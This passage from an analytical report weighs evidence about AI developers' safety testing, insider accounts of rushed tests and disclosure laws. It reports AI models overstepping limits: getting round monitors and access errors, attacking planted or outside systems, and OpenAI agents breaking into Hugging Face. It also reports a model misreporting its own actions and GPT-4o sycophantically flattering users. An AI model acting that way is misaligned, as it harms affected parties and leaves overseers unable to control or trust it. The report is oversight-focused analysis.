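The two models can be compared roughly by taking both sets of figures as real-world rates and counting every incident as equally bad. Astra misbehaves seriously 0.072 percentage points less often than Sol on ordinary tasks, but 23 percentage points more often on AISI's tasks, a gap about 320 times as large. On these assumptions, Astra is the safer model overall if fewer than about 1 task in 320 resembles AISI's. That is surely true of most customers' work, but it might not be true of a laboratory that runs hacking tests all day.

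One of OpenAI's other results is harder to reconcile with AISI's. In the trap built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, which also tests hacking under frustration, Sol attacked the planted systems 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. AISI found the opposite ranking. The most likely explanation is that the two tests offered different temptations. OpenAI planted two vulnerable services next to the assigned task, while AISI's scenarios offered a long route through strangers' software projects. Astra may have learned to leave the first kind of target alone without learning the general rule.

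### The critics and OpenAI's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had already suggested this at the launch. In a comment quoted by Transformer, Greenblatt was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero. It looked like "whack-a-mole" to Greenblatt, as if OpenAI had suppressed particular symptoms without fixing the underlying tendency.

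This objection can be unfair, because a critic who counts both a high rate and a zero against the model would accept no result in OpenAI's favor. But the objection can still be tested. If it is right, improvements should be largest where OpenAI was looking and smaller elsewhere.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking planted systems during hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
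| Following improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Getting round a monitor that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated Codex work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Attempting a full attack on an outside project | Souly and colleagues | 6% | 29% |

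The table partly supports Greenblatt. The misbehaviour disappeared in the first two tests, which drew on the Hugging Face incident. It fell by 50–70% in most of the others and rose in the only test in the table that OpenAI didn't design. The third row doesn't fit, because that test has no obvious link to the incident. OpenAI also built that test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on it.

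*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, concludes that OpenAI's results support the claim that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but don't show that it will reliably stay within scope everywhere. The evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion.

OpenAI soon wrote something similar. According to the change log, on September 9 it expanded the alignment chapter's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also specified which tests it had built after training, rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded, and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". On September 22 it noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an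 appendix. OpenAI doesn't say in the log whether critics prompted any of these changes.

The claim that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" appears unchanged in both OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* and the revised card. The log runs to September 29 but has no entry for the figures AISI published on September 28. The card's AISI section still gives 60 of 499, with no sign that a more realistic test found 29%.

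### What outside tests can't explain

AISI's results show that OpenAI's conclusion was too broad. They say much less about why OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI writes in the card that it found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its alignment tests made it confident in releasing the model anyway. AISI's findings weaken that reason, because Astra ignored limits more often than Sol in at least one dangerous setting. But OpenAI had AISI's early results by launch day, since it published them. It may have sincerely judged that filters and monitoring would cover the risk, or it may have been determined to launch whatever AISI found. AISI would have measured the same behaviour in either case, so its findings barely help distinguish between these explanations (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

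Dates can also wrongly suggest that an outside test and a release decision are connected. AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on the day the press revealed that OpenAI had cancelled a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, OpenAI had known AISI's early findings for at least 25 days.

Even a rule announced in advance doesn't help much if it is vague. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to hold back scaling if the company's ability to monitor its models fell beyond "a certain level". Transformer complained that nobody knows what that level is. Without a number, an outside tester could measure the decline exactly and still not know whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

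### Auditors inside the company

To find out why a release changed, someone would have to see records from the time, such as memos, planned launch dates and forecasts of computing power. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the developer kept its safety commitments. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

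Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the idea, but four days later OpenAI had not announced its own plan, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

The terms are much better than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories set in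 advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

METR had already worked with a smaller version of this access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on private evidence, so readers know which ones require trusting METR.

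Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture gives evaluators more access than other outside testing does, but they look less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, and talk directly to staff. That is close to what a reader of system cards would want. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Accenture's business includes helping other companies deploy AI, so it would lose a lot if it fell out with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

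Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is not really independent, since it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. The point about authority also matters less here than it would for a regulator. METR would need power to stop a release, but to report why one changed, it needs only to see the records and be free to publish. The risk that Anthropic will end the arrangement is more serious, especially if it did keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Six people also can't follow every decision at a company of Anthropic's size.

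The greater problem is which records they can see. A risk-assessment team has test results and safety memos, but it may not have the finance department's forecasts or the sales team's launch plans, where a commercial reason for a delay would appear. The exception for legally privileged material could also cover important discussions if Anthropic's lawyers took part in them.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a good first case because METR already had a team inside the company when Amodei announced the delay. A memo from before the decision that recommended a delay because the misuse filters were too weak would be strong evidence for the stated reason. If METR had also seen the forecasts and found enough computing power for a launch on the original date, the rival explanation of a computing shortage would be unlikely.

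## Weighing press and insider accounts of shortened testing

Until METR or another embedded evaluator reports on a launch, most of what outsiders know about a developer's testing comes from the developer or its staff. Several times since 2024, current and former OpenAI employees have told reporters that the company rushed safety tests to meet a launch date. These accounts can fill gaps in a system card, but the insiders have opinions and sometimes grievances, and the reporter chooses whom to quote.

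### Five things to check

An insider account is most useful when the source saw what they describe. Reporters often call their sources "familiar with the matter", which could mean someone who ran the tests or a colleague who only heard about them. If the report names the source, readers can at least check when that person worked at the company.

Several sources are better evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is three times as likely to report a rushed test when the test was rushed as when it wasn't. If two people each saw the test and report that it was rushed, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 = 9. If the second person only heard about it from the first, the ratio stays near 3.

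An account is stronger when it includes details that someone could check, such as a date or the name of a test, rather than only a word like "reckless". If one of those details is wrong, the company or a colleague can show that it is.

An insider's possible motives are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't make the account false. A safety researcher may want a bigger budget, and a former employee may want revenge or have joined a competitor. People who criticise their own team's work are more believable than people who criticise someone else's.

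The company may deny the reported testing time ("we tested it for a month") or only dispute that it was too short ("a week was enough"). If the company accepts the reported time, it no longer matters much who the anonymous sources were.

Complaints about short testing also fail to distinguish between calendar days, hours of work and thoroughness. Five people working 40-hour weeks for 26 weeks put in 5,200 hours, while a hundred people working one such week put in 4,000. The second schedule has 96% less calendar time but only 23% less work. Neither figure measures thoroughness, such as whether anyone tried the kind of conversation in which the model behaves worst.

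Automation can run thousands of test questions overnight, but some research takes time however many people work on it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes, for example, a study in which OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

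### Who talks and who stays silent

AI companies usually make staff sign confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks. The next month whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a page on a Japanese site that records AI controversies.

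These agreements are most effective at silencing the people who know the most. Current staff could lose their jobs by talking. Former staff have less to lose, but their knowledge is older, so named critics have often seen the least of the latest model. Anonymous sources have to leave out details that would identify them, such as which meeting they attended, but outsiders need those details to check the story. A vague account may come from someone who knows very little or someone who is being careful.

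In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave its staff a new reason for caution when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, and that the IT department had never removed her access, which she had once needed for work.

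OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's statement that it acted "after a thorough investigation". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the effect on future testimony is much the same either way, because everyone still at OpenAI saw people with close links to outside investigators lose their jobs. A lack of complaints about the next launch will therefore be only weak evidence that the testing went well.

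Reporters' choices can bias the picture the other way. If 400 people at a company know something about its testing, and 2% of them would call any schedule reckless, a reporter could find eight critics of a good test. Eight people who separately give the same number of days for the testing are much better evidence, since unhappy employees have no reason to settle on the same false number.

Some articles also cite critics who know nothing about the case. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* covers how OpenAI tested a model, but its headline includes one researcher's estimate that AI has a 99.999999% chance of dooming humanity. That estimate doesn't help readers judge how long the tests took.

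News organisations can have interests of their own. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since December 2023 over the use of its articles, as 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう also records. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, according to a disclosure in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither fact shows that a particular story is wrong, but readers should know both.

### GPT-4o: one week and sixteen weeks

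OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In July the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) cited three anonymous people who said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. One of the three told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

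The best source in the story is a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for these tests, because he had direct knowledge and was admitting a fault in his own team's work. He confirmed that the tests took one week and said this was enough time to complete them, but he admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach.

He also gave details that colleagues could have contradicted. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time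 to study the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and promised more time in future. OpenAI did not deny that testing took a week, so the dispute is over whether that was enough.

The fallback plan makes it less damning that the launch party was planned before the tests, since OpenAI could have held the party and launched the older version if the results were bad. The warning to the advisory group is more worrying, because money can buy more testers but does much less to help a small group of advisers think through a bad result.

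OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published on August 8, 87 days after the launch, describes a much longer process. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke a total of 45 languages, worked on changing versions of the model for about 16 weeks, from early March to late June. The last six weeks came after the launch. The testers concentrated on the new ability to hold spoken conversations. Held told the Post that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which probably explains the later dates. The card divides the testing into four phases but doesn't date them, so readers can't tell how much the testers had finished by the launch on May 13.

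The two accounts describe different work. The Post's sources described the catastrophic-risk tests, while the 16 weeks cover outside testers' search for many kinds of problem, mostly with the voice feature. OpenAI writes in the October edition of the card, *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), that it ran the catastrophic-risk tests throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The representative's account fits this, because the team had already tested an earlier version. The testing squeezed into one week was probably the final sweep.

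The card is consistent with the Post's account but leaves out what worried the Post's sources. In it, OpenAI mentions the advisory group's review as part of its safety process but gives no indication that the group had been warned to expect a rush.

### What the lawsuits added

Since August 2025, ChatGPT users and the families of users who died have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. Several of their complaints include the one-week claim, but on testing they mostly repeat the Post rather than provide new evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought the first of the cases discussed here, and Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out their claims. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) use almost the same sentences as each other.

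The claims became stronger as lawyers repeated them:

| Point | Washington Post, 2024 | Raine complaint | Carrier complaint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost | Tests took one week; no planned length given | Months cut to one week, "according to reports" | Months cut to one week, stated as fact |
| Who complained about the party | One of three people "familiar with the matter" | "An OpenAI employee" | "An employee" |
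| Who refused more time | Leaders set the date; employees complained | Altman, personally | Altman, personally |

The Post never said how long the tests were supposed to take, so its report doesn't support "months". The person who complained about the party may not have been an employee. Edelson PC also cites William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed" safety work, and introduces his remark with "After the rushed launch". But according to the Post, Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he could not have seen that week of tests. He may still be right about OpenAI's habits.

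The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in the year, and that Altman moved the date to May 13 to beat a Google event on May 14. Neither claim is in the Post's report. Together they would give a clear commercial reason for the short schedule. The dates fit, but OpenAI might have chosen the day before Google's event even if it had always planned a May launch. An internal plan showing the original date would be much better evidence.

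A complaint states what the plaintiffs hope to prove. Tech Justice Law (2025) said that the Raines expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release. Murati's testimony in another lawsuit makes the story about Altman somewhat more plausible, though it concerns his behavior on another occasion. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her saying that Altman had wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

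The lawsuits concern harm to users' mental health, while the shortened tests covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Another month of those tests would probably not have shown how GPT-4o responds to a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages.

Edelson PC has better evidence on that point, from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. OpenAI told the court that the model had passed thorough mental health testing, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Both claims could be true if OpenAI ran many tests that were all too short to show the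 problem. A longer schedule would then have helped only if someone had used the extra time to test longer conversations.

### o3: days against six months

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people, who described shorter, less thorough tests with fewer resources. OpenAI expected to release its reasoning model o3 the following week.

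Eight people is a good number of sources, and some of them seem to have had direct knowledge. Windows Central quotes someone involved in testing o3, who said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and blamed demand for a faster release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes "one current tester" who also used the word "reckless". This may well be the same person, since both articles retell the Financial Times report. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that companies are in a rush and that no law makes them tell the public what their models can do. He was criticizing the whole industry, so his comment adds no evidence about o3's schedule.

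OpenAI's own documents support the figure for GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company writes that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and did its own adversarial testing of the launch version about seven months later, on March 10, 2023. But most of that time can't have been spent on the finished model, because the experts had early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards.

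The comparison with "days" depends on which testing is counted. GPT-4 had about seven months between the first outside testers and the launch, and GPT-4o had about ten weeks. GPT-4o had about a week of catastrophic-risk tests on its final version, and GPT-4's report gives no comparable figure. The Financial Times may have compared the whole testing period for GPT-4 with only the last stage for newer models. Even so, a fall from seven months to ten weeks is large, and testing time did shrink unless several of the eight people were badly mistaken.

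According to Windows Central, a person who knew about GPT-4's testing said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. Automated tests might have found these abilities sooner. But if they appeared only after people had learned to use the model well, a few days of testing would miss them, however many computers OpenAI used.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes one of the sources' two more specific complaints, that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI could support this claim by running a few of the same tests on both and publishing the scores.

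The other complaint was about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on specialised material. OpenAI had promised to do this to see how much a model could help with something like a biological weapon if someone trained it for the purpose. The anonymous sources said that OpenAI had done it only with older and weaker models. Readers can partly check this against OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which gives a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o on one biological task but none for a fine-tuned version of a newer model.

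Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time, answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that nobody had set a standard requirement for methods like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and was open about what it did. OpenAI did not deny in these replies that testers had only days.

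Automation is a reasonable explanation for running the same tests in less time, but it can't explain why OpenAI didn't test fine-tuned versions of its newer models. The sources and the company therefore largely agree about how much calendar time testing took but disagree about how thorough it was, and the published record supports the sources' account on fine-tuning.

Neither side's account shows why the schedule became shorter. The sources blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, while OpenAI credited better tools. Both may have contributed, since a company under pressure would welcome better tools. Short outside tests continued after 2025. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

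### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that praised them lavishly and agreed with almost anything, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. Users mocked it at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had no system card because OpenAI published cards describing its safety testing only for big launches.

OpenAI explained itself in two posts. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison called this post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to the reports engineers write after a system fails. In it, OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", that it had launched the update anyway because users in a small trial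 liked it, and that this was "the wrong call".

Few developers have published anything so frank about a release decision. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the Times in November 2025, interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their account is less flattering. Some employees spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, but others had OpenAI's approval, so the sources were not all critics. The Times account agrees with OpenAI's on the main dates and on the trial with users.

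The accounts come closest to contradicting each other on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to keep users talking and to validate them with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

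OpenAI's sentence could still be literally true. The team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without writing the word in its test report, or opened the channel after the formal test. OpenAI did say it had discussed the risk "for a while". The Times mentions the channel before it describes the release, but doesn't give the date the channel opened. That date and the first day's messages would probably settle the question. Until someone publishes them, the fairest reading is that at least some staff saw the specific problem and OpenAI described their warning as vaguer than it was.

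The two accounts mostly agree on why OpenAI shipped the update, but OpenAI left out an important part. It wrote that people in the trial had liked the model, while four employees told the Times that those people were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made such return rates an important measure of success. OpenAI's post includes "usage patterns" in a general list of what its trials measure, but it doesn't say that those patterns favoured this update. The omission makes the launch sound like a mistake about quality, when the company also had a commercial reason to want it.

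OpenAI also said less than it could have about the withdrawal. It told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced" responses. The Times reports that this version, from late March, was also too flattering, and Altman complained publicly at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made the model annoying. OpenAI kept the March version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The withdrawal removed the worse update, but not all of the flattery that OpenAI gave as its reason.

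Nobody in either account complains mainly about the number of days of testing. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways but had no sycophancy test that could stop a launch, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Running the same tests for more days would have produced the same good scores. The people who caught the problem were using their own judgement, which OpenAI gave less weight than the trial.

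After the episode, OpenAI promised in the May 2025 post to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. Until then it had used tests for deception mostly to track its progress. It kept that promise when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model misreported its own actions. That makes the stated reason for the cancellation more believable. The promise also makes it harder to explain why OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a similar fault.

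### Two warnings from 2026

The strongest recent insider account rests on emails written months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so hindsight did not shape them. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes the emails, which its reporters saw. Two employees wrote them to top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

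These emails do well on most of the checks. The employees wrote them before the break-in, so hindsight can't have influenced them, and anyone who disputes the story can ask to see the messages. However, the reporters may have seen only part of the correspondence. The complaint is also about monitoring, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any particular test short.

The emails change how to read OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident led it to tighten its controls on training and testing. Executives had heard a similar warning months earlier and pressed on because of the release schedule. The incident may still be what finally made OpenAI act.

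A later account has more sources but less detail about any one decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, cited more than two dozen people who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Six days later, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. The article shows that worries about unreleased models were circulating before the announcement, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented a safety concern to excuse a late product.

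The article still gives only modest support to Anthropic's stated reason. Its sources describe a fear of losing control that people at two companies share. That fear fits Anthropic's limits on its own staff's use of a new model better than it fits the delay in public release, which Amodei blamed on weak misuse filters. The pause may also have begun before the article appeared, so some of the sources could have been repeating what their managers had told them.

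## Whether legal duties make developers' statements more reliable

When OpenAI said in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o, it mainly risked bad publicity if the claim was wrong. Since January 1, 2026, a developer that misleads people about catastrophic risk has also risked a fine in California. Other laws penalise false statements to European regulators, investors and courts. How much each law helps a reader who wants to know why a release changed depends on whether the developer has to give a reason and whether the public can read it.

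### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models whose training computation exceeds a very high threshold. Its strictest duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the main provisions. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

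The list does not include the reason for the release decision. The closest requirement is that the developer's framework describe how it reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", which covers the procedure but not the reason. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. So California, like the Seoul commitments, requires a company to explain a new policy but not a new launch date.

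Developers don't have to produce a report on a delayed model until they release it, or on a cancelled model at all. California may still have received information about GPT-6.1 Astra, because large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

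SB 53's deadline is a real improvement, because Google could argue in 2025 that its promise to publish a report had no date. SpaceXAI dated its Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch, which would be a breach if the law covers the model and the company had not posted the required details elsewhere. SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving access to a few chosen companies can therefore count as deployment, which Anthropic's own policy left unclear in the case of Mythos Preview.

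Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could obtain it. This rule doesn't help if the developer never wrote the reason into the report.

### What the ban on misleading statements covers

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It also covers statements made outside system cards, such as in essays or interviews.

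If a company delayed a model because it was short of computing power but blamed the danger of biological weapons, that could well be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. But the law applies the term "catastrophic risk" only to events that kill more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The ban would be harder to apply to OpenAI's explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which was that the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions. A company can also avoid the ban by saying only that a model isn't ready.

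The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

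For some types of incident, legislators also limited the reporting duty to cases that cause actual harm. SB 53 imposed no duty on OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and asked California to extend the law to models still in training. The request may have been sincere, though one expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

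### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to give a reason. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the regulator for these models, normally before release. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the developer must justify accepting the model's risks, name conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead.

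The public can't read the full report. The Code calls for companies to publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The report also explains why a company went ahead with a model, so a cancelled model would not need one. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these developers. The maximum fine, including for misleading information, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

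OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to meet both California and EU requirements. In it, OpenAI promises to "document a justification" for accepting a model's risks, including when that justification might stop holding. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so OpenAI arguably has a legal duty to write this justification, even though the statute never mentions one. If OpenAI kept its promise, it has a written justification for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. That document may not discuss the model's tendency to leave out obstacles, since the framework concerns disasters on the scale of those SB 53 covers.

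New York's RAISE Act follows the approach of California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws. Under the amended act, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, so the act could not have produced evidence about releases in 2026.

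A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 preview shows that a government request can change a launch, but readers know about that request because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

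| Source | In force | Must it give a reason for the release decision? | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | January 1, 2026 | No | Yes, with redactions |
| EU Model Report | Fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Yes, for going ahead | At most a summary |
| RAISE Act disclosures | January 1, 2027 | No | The framework, yes |
| US voluntary testing | Called for in June 2026 | No known duty | No |

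### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53.

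The argument is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for risks and another for safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires strong protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". According to the risk column, a model that can get round OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. But that warning applies "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

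OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to the safeguard as well. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the company's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI always meant the safeguard to apply only to models with both abilities. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, as does Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

On the wording alone, the critics have the better case. The safeguards column contains its own conditions, such as whether OpenAI is using the model internally or releasing it, so readers would expect to find any condition about autonomy there too. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and the misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy.

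The interpretation matters because OpenAI did not have the safeguard in place. OpenAI concedes in the card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the safeguards report such a model needs.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the model had shown none on substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it admits in the system card that it has no robust test for this ability. It also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model produce new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's conclusion less secure, though it doesn't prove that the model could run a whole attack alone.

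OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It cautiously treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it accepted a lack of evidence as good enough, so it didn't need a safeguard that it didn't have.

The disputed rule covers internal use. Even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI might have met the rule by restricting how its own staff used the model while still selling it to customers. A breach would show that OpenAI neglected a safeguard, but not why it launched the model when it did.

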